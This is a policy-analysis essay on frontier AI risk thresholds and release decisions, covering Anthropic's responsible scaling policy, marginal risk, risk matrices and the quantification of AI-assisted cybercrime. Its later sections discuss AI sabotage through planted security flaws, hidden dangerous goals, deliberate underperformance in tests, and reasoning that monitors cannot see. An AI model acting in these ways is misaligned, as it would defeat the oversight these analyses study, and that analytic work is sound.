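Capabilities are easier to test than probabilities, but the advantage shrinks as the capability gets broader. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the clearest case. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if AI progress runs, or can be expected to run, at double its normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improved threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall, doubling the rate would mean fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

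Deciding whether that has happened requires guessing how fast progress would have been without AI. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that confidently ruling out an earlier version of the threshold was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It clarified the definition in April and revised it in July. Under the July wording, the threshold is not met if AI makes research dramatically faster than it would be without AI but overall progress stays constant or slows because other factors are holding it back. This is reasonable, since the threshold is meant to catch AI progress that feeds on itself. But the change took effect on July 8, and outside reviewers then assessed the company's models as of July 15.

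METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had access to unpublished company data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated from the private version of the report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

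On November 10, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had now met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that acting on expectations has an advantage, because benchmark trends reveal faster research only after it has taken place. But a verdict based on forecasts is harder to check, and estimates of the probability of harm have much the same weakness. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing the forecasts for future models, so readers can't assess the evidence for the company's conclusion.

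A threshold that works as an early warning should be crossed while the risk is still low, so that there is time to build safeguards. METR's finding of low risk therefore doesn't show that the threshold was badly placed. It does show that "the model has crossed the threshold" and "the model is too dangerous" are separate claims, and a company that uses the threshold alone to judge whether a model is too dangerous may stop too early or too late.

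Tests can also miss abilities that a model already has. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. The EU Code requires a safety margin partly because of this problem. Anthropic's first policy also had a sixfold buffer, but the company dropped it in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing could not yet support a precise figure.

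Comparing abilities across companies is even harder. OpenAI has proposed shared capability limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are difficult to compare between laboratories and do not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published the values for its own models, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

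### From acceptable risk to justified risk

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, came close to setting a fixed limit on risk, but gave no number. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 replaced this commitment on February 24, 2026. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether and why it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks.

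The new standard resembles the cost-benefit rule, again without numbers. If the benefit in the example rose from $2 billion to $20 billion, the developer would have a better argument under the new standard but would be no closer to meeting the old one. Anthropic has described the Risk Reports as documents that quantify risk, yet the policy does not require a probability or a value for the benefits. The main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) are in words, such as that the expected harm from known misalignment "is low", so a reader cannot work out how much benefit would justify a risk of that size.

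Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, but the old policy bound only Anthropic, regardless of what the others did. If careful developers paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

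The policy therefore separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most at the automated research threshold, where Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following this recommendation on its own. It plans instead to carry out ambitious security research, log all critical development work, and use AI to search the logs for threats.

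Dropping the commitment removes one incentive to build safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, explains that they were supposed to create urgency. If a company has promised not to train a model until a safeguard is ready, everyone who wants the model has a reason to get the safeguard built. Anthropic hopes that its new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals, will have the same effect. But these goals are explicitly not hard commitments, and missing one does not delay a model.

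GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. It credits the new reports with adding transparency, though they still rely largely on what the company says about itself, and warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The first point is persuasive if Anthropic would have broken the old commitment under pressure. Nobody knows whether it would have, since by its own account the situation had not arisen. Dropping the commitment also removes a deterrent, because a company that breaks a public promise has to explain itself.

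The policy advocate Nathan Calvin is harsher. He says one reason to doubt Anthropic is its new policy, which abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot show that the risk is under control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including very aggressive filtering of biology questions and the delay of a model. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these sacrifices were substantial but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. Amodei's list is evidence that Anthropic is sometimes willing to hold back, but it does not answer Calvin's concern about what would oblige the company to do so when it is unwilling.

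The final decision belongs to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who also makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, after approving a Risk Report. External review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and its public version leaves out important information.

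### Matching a competitor's safeguards

Anthropic kept some commitments to delay, but they depend on what its competitors do. If it has a model past the automated research threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay for as long as it keeps a significant lead. If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it does.

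A separate clause covers individual safeguards. If a competitor adopts one that is significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could do the same at comparable or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, though it will not necessarily delay a release to do so. Suppose a rival of the developer in the example has bought the safeguard against hazard B for $300 million. The developer should then try to match it, even though the safeguard averts only $90 million of expected harm. If the rival had paid just $100 million because its systems were easier to modify, the clause would not apply. The clause depends on how the two companies' costs compare, and the amount of harm averted matters only in deciding whether the improvement is significant.

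This clause works somewhat like relevant good practice in the nuclear industry, and it avoids the need to agree on the value of a life. But unlike a nuclear operator, Anthropic decides for itself whether the costs are comparable, and no inspector asks why a safeguard is missing. The clause also cannot require a safeguard that no competitor has adopted.

None of these commitments covers a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for rewriting the policy. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in such cases, and it remains free to pause at any time, so the outcome would depend on the judgement of whoever was running the company.

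### What one developer's restraint achieves

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to a chosen baseline, such as the models already available. Suppose that in the example a rival's model is already on the market and creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of hazard B. The developer's model is about as capable, so most attackers who would use it can use the rival's instead. Releasing the developer's model raises the total chance from 10 in 100,000 to 11 in 100,000. Its risk is 1 in 10,000 when assessed alone, but its marginal risk is 1 in 100,000.

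The safeguard makes a model 90% less useful to attackers, but if only one of the two developers adopts it, attackers will use the other's model.

| Who buys the safeguard | Total chance during the year | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Neither developer | 11 in 100,000 | 11 |
| One developer | 10.1 in 100,000 | 10.1 |
| Both developers | 1.1 in 100,000 | 1.1 |

The first developer to buy the safeguard spends $300 million to avert 0.9 expected deaths, a benefit valued at $9 million. The cost is 33 times the benefit, so the developer would not have to buy it even under a disproportion factor of 10. If both developers buy the safeguard, they spend $600 million to avert 9.9 expected deaths, valued at $99 million, and the cost is about 6 times the benefit. Under the same factor, a regulator looking at both companies would require both to buy it, while each company looking only at its own marginal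 risk would find that it need not. The developers are right that restraint by one of them achieves little in these conditions, but that doesn't make the total risk acceptable or mean that nobody should act to reduce it.

The example also assumes that the rival ignores what the first developer does. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, rejects that assumption in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a safety practice, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In the table, the second developer's safeguard averts nine expected deaths once the first has acted, so persuading a rival can be worth ten times as much as the first safeguard alone. Amodei admits that a company has more influence when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the whole field. His evidence is his own experience of recruiting.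 Any developer that believes itself more careful than the others could also use his argument to justify building the next model.

Companies sometimes hold back alone. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve its security and alignment work. The leading US companies are often only a few months apart, so six weeks is a noticeable sacrifice. OpenAI says it paused the training of its most capable models even though this hurt its competitive position and it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. These pauses show that restraint is possible under competition, but they were short, and a company can accept a six-week delay more easily than a year-long one.

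According to InfoCom, OpenAI wants common standards so that companies taking more precautions do not fall behind, but it does not say who would enforce them. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all the relevant developers. Both companies are in effect asking for a regulator to assess developers together rather than one at a time.

### Choosing the baseline

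The size of a marginal risk depends on what the model is compared with. The model in the example adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of hazard B compared with a world without AI, but only 1 in 100,000 compared with the rival's existing model. It might add almost nothing compared with an even more capable model that another company is expected to release next month, and the developer could use that forecast to excuse releasing its own model before the other one exists.

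The comparison also depends on how people can get the existing model. If its weights are public, nobody can withdraw it, and holding back a similar model will not take the ability away from attackers. If a rival developer offers it only as an online service, that developer can still add filters or switch it off. A fair baseline therefore counts what attackers can do with the model despite its safeguards, which may be much less than what it can do in a laboratory.

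Some thresholds use a baseline from a fixed date, which later releases by the company or its rivals cannot shift. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares the model with a world that has access only to the best AI models of 2023. For biological weapons, OpenAI's 2025 framework compares the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021.

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The reservation in Google DeepMind's framework is broader, since the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

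### The ratchet

A moving baseline can let the total risk rise without any single release looking dangerous. Suppose the models already available create a 1 in a million chance per year of hazard B, and each new release raises that chance by a quarter. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what already exists. After ten releases, the chance is about 9 in a million. After 21, it passes 1 in 10,000, which is a thousand times the extended UK limit. If four companies each release two models a year, 21 releases take less than three years.

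Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so a developer that justifies its release by pointing to competitors' models helps those competitors justify their later releases. A fixed baseline prevents this. If the baseline stays at the original 1 in a million, the tenth release brings the total to nine times that level, and a regulator can see how much the industry's releases have raised the risk.

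Defenders of marginal risk can reply that it is still the right measure of what a single decision changes. If attackers can already download an equivalent model, withholding another one deprives honest users and protects hardly anyone. This argument is good when the models really are equivalent, but weaker for a frontier model, which is marketed on its ability to do things other models cannot. Those new abilities are likely to bring the additional danger.

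Anthropic's policy also contains some protection against the ratchet. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If Anthropic relies on marginal risk while the industry's total risk is high, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report.

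These requirements are useful because a developer that has to report the total risk cannot justify a release only by how little risk it adds. But they do not set a total at which the increases must stop. A regulator could combine the two measures by capping the risk from all available models and using marginal risk only to choose between releases that fit under the cap. It would then need to estimate the total probability of harm, and developers adopted capability thresholds to avoid having to make that estimate.

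## Can probability and severity be merged into one figure?

A regulator that estimated the probability of each harm could multiply it by the harm's severity to get a single figure, then use that figure to compare a cyberattack with a pandemic, or either of them with the price of a safeguard. Critics want to keep probability and severity separate, because a frequent small loss and a rare catastrophe can produce the same figure.

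### What the product leaves out

Hazards A and B in the invented example each have an expected harm of $100 million a year. If the release continued for ten years and neither chance changed, each would have an expected cost of $1 billion. Hazard A would happen twice on average, so $1 billion is a fair guide to what it would cost. Hazard B would have a 99.9% chance of never happening and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing $1 trillion, so its actual cost over the decade could not be $1 billion.

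A developer can also learn from hazard A after it happens once, but the first sign of hazard B might be 100,000 deaths.

Defenders of multiplying probability by severity can reply that expected harm measures how much effort a hazard deserves and was never meant as a forecast. If every death is equally bad, a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves as much effort as ten certain deaths. This is a good reply for a government that oversees thousands of unrelated hazards, because its gains and losses will roughly average out. It is weaker for a catastrophe so large that a society could not take the risk enough times for the results to average out.

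Readers can't work out the probability and severity of a harm from their product alone, such as an expected loss of $100 million. A developer should therefore publish both figures even if it decides by their product, which readers can calculate themselves.

Other measures keep more of the information. Ziosi and colleagues mention value at risk and conditional value at risk, which analysts derive from the whole range of possible losses. Value at risk is a loss that will be exceeded in no more than a stated share of years, such as 1%. For hazards A and B together it is $500 million, with or without the safeguard, because B is far too rare to affect it. A developer that looked only at this measure would therefore see no reason to guard against B. Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst 1% of years, which the safeguard reduces from about $10.5 billion to $1.5 billion.

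### How a risk matrix can rank risks wrongly

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other. The analyst gives each cell a rating, such as low, medium or high, before placing any hazard in it. Organisations use these grids to assess risks in many fields, such as road building and counterterrorism.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that even a four-cell matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller risk. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. The matrix rates a hazard high if both figures are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. Suppose also that worse accidents are rarer, so that each hazard's frequency is 0.75 minus its severity.

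| Severity | Frequency | Severity × frequency | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.09 | Medium |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

Under these assumptions, every hazard rated medium has a smaller product of probability and severity than every hazard rated low, so dealing with the medium hazards first would be worse than choosing the order at random.

The assumption that worse accidents are rarer is realistic, partly because people work hardest to prevent the worst ones. It probably holds for AI too, since developers concentrate their safeguards on catastrophic misuse.

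Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%, and can give the same rating to very different risks. Suppose the developer in the example uses a matrix in which "unlikely" means below 1 in 1,000 and "severe" means above $1 billion. Hazard B is unlikely and severe both with and without the safeguard, so the developer could spend $300 million to make the catastrophe ten times less likely without changing its rating.

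Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for this problem in Canadian data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more severe infections were rarer. The low category covered a thousandfold range of risk, from 0.003 to 3, but the matrix did not rank any of the real infections wrongly. To find an error, the researchers had to generate extra hazards from a curve fitted to the data. The matrix rated one of these, with a risk of 0.21, as medium and the real TT virus, with a risk of 3, as low. They concluded that the problem was limited in practice and that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

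Their data also give a reason to doubt multiplication. They used judgement to give each infection a severity score between 10 and 100,000. HIV has the top score but is so rare in donated blood that its probability times its severity is only 0.1. The TT virus is in the mildest category, yet its product is 30 times as high because it is common. Someone who finds this ranking absurd might blame the severity scores or the multiplication before blaming the matrix. The rankings Cox calls wrong are wrong only if the product is the right standard. His complaint about coarse ratings doesn't depend on that, and it is serious enough to make a matrix a poor basis for deciding which safeguards to buy.

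### Aversion to large accidents

Many people think one accident that kills 100,000 people is worse than 100,000 accidents that kill one person each. An analyst can include this aversion to large accidents in a single figure by raising the number of deaths, N, to a power:

weighted harm = probability × Nᵃ × value of one death

If the exponent *a* is 1, the result is ordinary expected harm. If it is above 1, each death counts for more when other people die in the same accident. The Dutch nuclear rule implies an exponent of 2. The table shows hazard B under several exponents. The expected harm from hazard A stays at $100 million because A kills nobody.

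| Exponent | Weighted harm from B without the safeguard | Weighted harm from B with the safeguard | Best option under the cost-benefit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $10 million | Release without the safeguard |
| 1.2 | $1 billion | $100 million | Release with the safeguard |
| 1.5 | $32 billion | $3.2 billion | Hold back |
| 2 | $10 trillion | $1 trillion | Hold back |

The safeguard becomes worth buying at an exponent of about 1.1, and holding the model back becomes the best option at about 1.44. Probability and severity can therefore be merged without treating hazards A and B as equal. But a small change in the exponent can reverse the decision, and no measurement determines which exponent is right.

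Some reasons for aversion concern harms that the death toll omits. A pandemic that kills 100,000 people may also overwhelm hospitals, close schools and make people afraid of one another. An analyst can add those losses to the severity without using an exponent. A very large disaster may also destroy the institutions that a society needs to recover, and the analyst should count that loss too.

The remaining claim, that a death matters more because others die at the same time, is much harder to defend. With an exponent of 1.2, each death from hazard B counts as much as ten deaths in separate accidents. A regulator with a limited budget would then choose to avert one expected death from hazard B over saving nine people from ordinary accidents, and would find it hard to explain that choice to those nine people.

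### Probabilities too small to measure

The more weight a catastrophe is given, the lower the probability at which a safeguard becomes worth buying. With an exponent of 1, the developer in the example should buy the safeguard if the chance of hazard B is above about 1 in 3,000 a year. That threshold falls to about 1 in 30,000 with an exponent of 1.2, and to about 1 in 300 million with an exponent of 2. A larger death toll also lowers the threshold. If the harm is severe enough, the developer would have to know whether its probability was above or below a threshold that nobody can distinguish from zero.

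Analysts cannot get such figures from experience. An analyst would need about 30,000 comparable years without the event to be 95% confident, from the record alone, that its yearly chance is below 1 in 10,000. Ten years without the event would be almost equally likely whether the true chance was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

Keeping probability and severity separate doesn't remove this difficulty, because a fixed limit on the probability requires the same estimate. A rule based on severity alone would avoid it, but would treat a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe the same as a 1 in 10 trillion chance. Analysts usually make a tiny probability easier to estimate by dividing the path to the harm into steps. Each step is more likely than the whole path, and they may have some evidence about it.

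### Putting figures on AI-assisted cybercrime

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, took this approach in one of the first systematic attempts to quantify a risk from AI. The work came mainly from SaferAI, the non-profit that also scored companies' safety frameworks. It consists of nine models, each of which multiplies four factors:

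annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The researchers combined types of attacker, target and method into scenarios. They removed unrealistic scenarios and near-duplicates, kept only those that AI seemed likely to make noticeably worse, and favoured attacks that had often happened before. The nine remaining scenarios range from deceptive emails sent by amateurs to spying by state-backed groups. The researchers counted only economic damage so that every scenario had the same unit, although an attack on a power or water system could also kill people.

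They then estimated a baseline, meaning the damage without useful help from AI. One model covers gangs of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized firms through a software flaw, steal and encrypt the firm's data, and demand a ransom. The researchers started from about 700 ransomware criminals and groups, estimated what share fitted each part of this description, and arrived at about ten gangs (plausible range 1 to 40). In the model, each gang makes about 200 attempts a year (range 75 to 500).

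An attempt succeeds only if every step does. The central estimates were 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code and 70% for gaining administrator access. Multiplying the estimates for all eight steps, from getting in to removing the stolen data, gives the attempt about an 8% chance of success.

To estimate how AI would change these numbers, the researchers used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench contains 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws. No data connect benchmark scores to the number of real attacks, so the researchers asked experts what they would expect if criminals had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. The experts gave estimates with ranges for the ransomware model, discussed their differences, and revised their answers.

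Each round required about 50 estimates from every expert, which was too much work to repeat for the other eight models. For those, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The last step was a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picked one expert, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplied the values, and repeated the process many times. This produced a distribution of annual damage as well as an average.

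With the best AI of October 2025, average damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine models. It was higher still with an AI that could solve the hardest benchmark tasks. The two exceptions were ransomware attacks on large firms and state espionage, where the simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder attackers. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the highest values and lowered the average. Part of the apparent fall in risk therefore came from how they expressed uncertainty.

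The spread of results in the ransomware model shows how much a merged figure can leave out. In the human experts' distribution, a few extreme outcomes raised the average so far that at least three-quarters of the simulated results were lower than this "expected" damage. Human and simulated experts' estimates of the chance that each step would succeed differed by less than 6% on average. But the simulated experts gave values up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers, and the human estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high.

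An expert whose estimate is far from the group's average ought to be less certain and give a wider range. Some did, but for others, the width of the range had almost no connection to the distance from the average. Nobody could check the estimates against the true values, and the whole group might have been far off.

Although Murray and colleagues want AI risk management to become quantitative, they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They think experts find extreme losses hard to estimate intuitively, and suggest modelling them separately. They add that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of harm above a certain amount instead of the expected harm. They still favour publishing numbers because experts can then see exactly which factor they disagree about, as they could here with the number of attackers.

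Cybercrime is also unusually easy to estimate, because it happens constantly and the harm is mostly financial. An analyst who modelled hazard B as a biological attack would have far fewer past cases for a baseline. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends relying on experts in such cases by noting that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does so successfully for power plants, but nuclear experts have decades of records of how reactor parts fail. If the number of ransomware gangs is uncertain by a factor of 40, an estimate for a biological attack could easily be wrong by more than a factor of ten, which is the difference between hazard B with and without the safeguard.

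### Adding up different risks

A developer that has estimated each risk must still judge the system as a whole. Companies' safety frameworks mostly assess one risk at a time and, as Ziosi and colleagues observe, often do not explain how to combine them. The simplest method is a weighted sum, with larger weights for the hazards that matter most. That is easy for two kinds of financial loss. It is much harder when one risk is a cyberattack, another is a pandemic, and a third is a gradual loss of trust in public information. (The choice of weights is also a value judgement.)

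Expected harms can be added together even if the hazards are connected. Suppose a model has two hazards, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing 100,000 people. The total is 20 expected deaths per year whether the hazards are independent or always happen together, perhaps because one method of defeating the safeguards enables both attacks. But the chance that both happen in the same year is 1 in 100 million if they are independent and 1 in 10,000 if they always happen together. The sum does not show this difference, which matters to anyone worried about losing 200,000 people at once. The sum can also be too low if one harm makes another worse, as when a cyberattack closes hospitals during a pandemic.

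Ratings in a risk matrix cannot be added together. According to the international standard on risk assessment techniques, as quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one. A developer could therefore rate fifty hazards as low and still be unable to tell whether they were acceptable together.

The cyber risk models also have this kind of problem. Murray and colleagues made each scenario narrow so that they could estimate it more accurately, so the nine together do not cover all cybercrime. Someone deciding whether to release an AI system would want to know its effect on cybercrime as a whole. Scenarios can also overlap. Criminals who steal passwords often sell them to others, and most of the damage may come when a buyer uses them in a ransomware attack. Separate risk models of the theft and the attack could count that damage twice.

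Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable. Under an established principle called "globally at least equivalent", a risk can be acceptable if the developer has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. If expected harm is the measure, removing a risk of financial loss would fully compensate for adding a risk of death with the same expected harm. But the people who would die gain nothing from protection against a financial loss. If a limit exists because each person has a right to some protection, reducing a different risk to different people cannot justify exceeding it.

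One unacceptable risk should be enough to stop a release when the harm is severe and irreversible. Trading one risk off against another is easier to defend when both could cause the same kind of harm to the same people, such as two ways of losing customers' money. Failing on one risk rules out only the release that the developer assessed. If the danger comes from one feature, or from letting anyone download the weights, the developer can remove the feature or restrict access and assess the system again.

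Many small risks can add up to a large one, so a system can be unacceptable even if each separate risk is acceptable. A regulator needs a limit for each severe harm and some check on the total risk.

### Testing the estimates

This dispute is partly about how well experts can estimate the probability and size of AI harms. If they can do so reasonably well, the case for merging the two figures is stronger. Comparing their forecasts with what happens would test this. If experts give 90% ranges for next year's ransomware attacks, about nine in ten of the actual figures should fall inside them. If only half do, anyone using their estimates should widen the ranges or increase the safety margin.

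The data for such a test are poor. International guidance on risk assessment recommends comparing predicted and actual outcomes, but Ziosi and colleagues report that databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports and are hard to combine. In cybercrime, attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims may hide a successful attack to protect their reputation. Mandatory incident reporting would help, particularly if it included failed attempts, because the cyber models require data on how often attacks fail.

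Analysts could also test individual steps of an attack in controlled studies, where some participants attempt a step with an AI's help and others without it. The difference in their success rates would replace an expert's guess. Murray and colleagues consider such studies costly and sometimes infeasible, since nobody can run a realistic trial of state spies attacking a government. The studies also measure only the AI systems that exist at the time.

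A single forecast that a catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance will probably never be tested, but a large set of forecasts can be. If experts gave each of 10,000 unrelated events a 1 in 1,000 chance, about ten should happen. If a hundred did, the experts would be underestimating rare events by a factor of ten. That would be a reason to distrust their figure for hazard B, even if hazard B never happened.

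## What release decisions in 2025 and 2026 show

Anthropic described the risk of catastrophe from several of its models in 2025 and 2026 as "very low", a forecast that nobody can score for accuracy. OpenAI released its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity after deciding that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The companies' documents are some evidence of which rule they follow, because they describe what the companies tested, which safeguards they added and what they then did with the model. But the documents come from the people who made the decisions, who may have had reasons they did not publish.

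### How Anthropic arrives at "very low"

Anthropic's sabotage risk reports concern the danger that a model will misuse its access to a powerful organisation, which is the reason for one of the company's capability thresholds. In the report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gives the example of a model that writes much of the organisation's code and plants security flaws in it. How much such sabotage adds to the risk of a later catastrophe is harder to quantify than hazard B's 100,000 deaths.

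Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk of sabotage as very low but "not fully negligible" for the models that Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025. They published the report that October, as practice for requirements that the company's policy might later impose. Because the models were already deployed, the report could not have been the basis for releasing them, though it could justify keeping them in use.

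To reach the verdict, Anthropic (2025) first gathered evidence about what Claude Opus 4 could do and tended to do, from capability tests, alignment audits, monitoring and experience with similar models. This evidence was strongly reassuring about plans that would require the model to work reliably for a long time without detection, but less so about single harmful actions. Anthropic then went through possible pathways to catastrophe and stated how reassured it was about each.

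This resembles dividing a cyberattack into steps, except that the analyst cannot add or multiply degrees of reassurance. A reader who knows only that each pathway is unlikely cannot tell whether the total risk is still very low, and the same is true of hazards rated low in a risk matrix.

Anthropic repeated the verdict almost word for word for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It was struggling to rule out that its models had crossed the automated research threshold, and had promised a sabotage report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Its policy at the time required a similar argument for any model that crossed the threshold. So when the test was unclear, Anthropic did part of what a clear positive result would have required, which seems sensible.

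Anthropic published its first full Risk Report the same month. Its sabotage argument starts with what Anthropic expected before testing the model, based on earlier models, the incentives training creates, and the difficulty of producing a coherently or subtly misaligned model. The results of the alignment assessment come afterwards. The report also has a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier company. These benefits do not help much with a decision about one model, because Anthropic would presumably still be a frontier company if it delayed the model by two months.

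METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is an outside review of another part of the February report, the claim that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR, which had seen some unpublished material, did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion and had significant criticisms of its analytical rigour. The risk could still have been very low, but an unconvincing argument would be enough to reject a safety case. Under Anthropic's policy, two executives make the final decision, so METR's finding did not oblige the company to withdraw anything.

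In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi thought that Anthropic was right to release the model, but that its release process was breaking down and was not on track to reliably give the right answer for Claude Opus 5.

### One label for a rising risk

Anthropic continued to rate risk as "very low" while acknowledging that it was increasing. It gave Claude Mythos Preview this rating but said that the risk was higher than for previous models, and that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 has the same rating, again with the qualification that earlier Sonnet models posed less risk. The label covers a wide range, like a band in a risk matrix, so risk can increase substantially without changing the rating.

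Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, relying partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which it had already released. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, whose risk Anthropic had rated very low, and it shows no new concerning alignment properties. This is a marginal-risk argument with Anthropic's own earlier model as the baseline. The argument is good if the rating for Fable 5 was right, but any mistake in that rating carries over to Opus 5.

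Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its general rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings. Its August Risk Report put the risk at "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

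Uncertainty is a good reason to raise a risk rating. Suppose a developer was sure that the chance of a catastrophe was 1 in a million, but now thinks there is a 10% probability that it is really 1 in 1,000. The developer's average estimate should rise to about 1 in 10,000, even though it has observed no catastrophe.

The higher rating did not prevent the next release. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it has released. Its policy does not ban release at any particular rating.

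### When finding nothing is reassuring

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside reading of the August report, traces part of the new verdict to two claims. The first, which it describes as an assumption, is that models are unlikely to carry out misaligned actions in secret, so a lack of evidence for such actions counts as evidence against them. The second is that the misalignment Anthropic knows about is concerning but not catastrophic. The post adds that deliberate underperformance in tests would be inherently hard to detect, and that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts from AISI's cyber testing when it published the report.

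A clean audit is more reassuring if the audit was likely to find a problem that existed. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden dangerous goal, and its audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit would detect such a goal 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1%. If it would detect the goal only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%.

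*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, another outside critique, gives three reasons to think detection might be weaker than the verdicts imply. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning miss any reasoning the model does not write down. Anthropic may underestimate how often models recognise a test. Most of the evaluators are models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique concludes that some verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, but it does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

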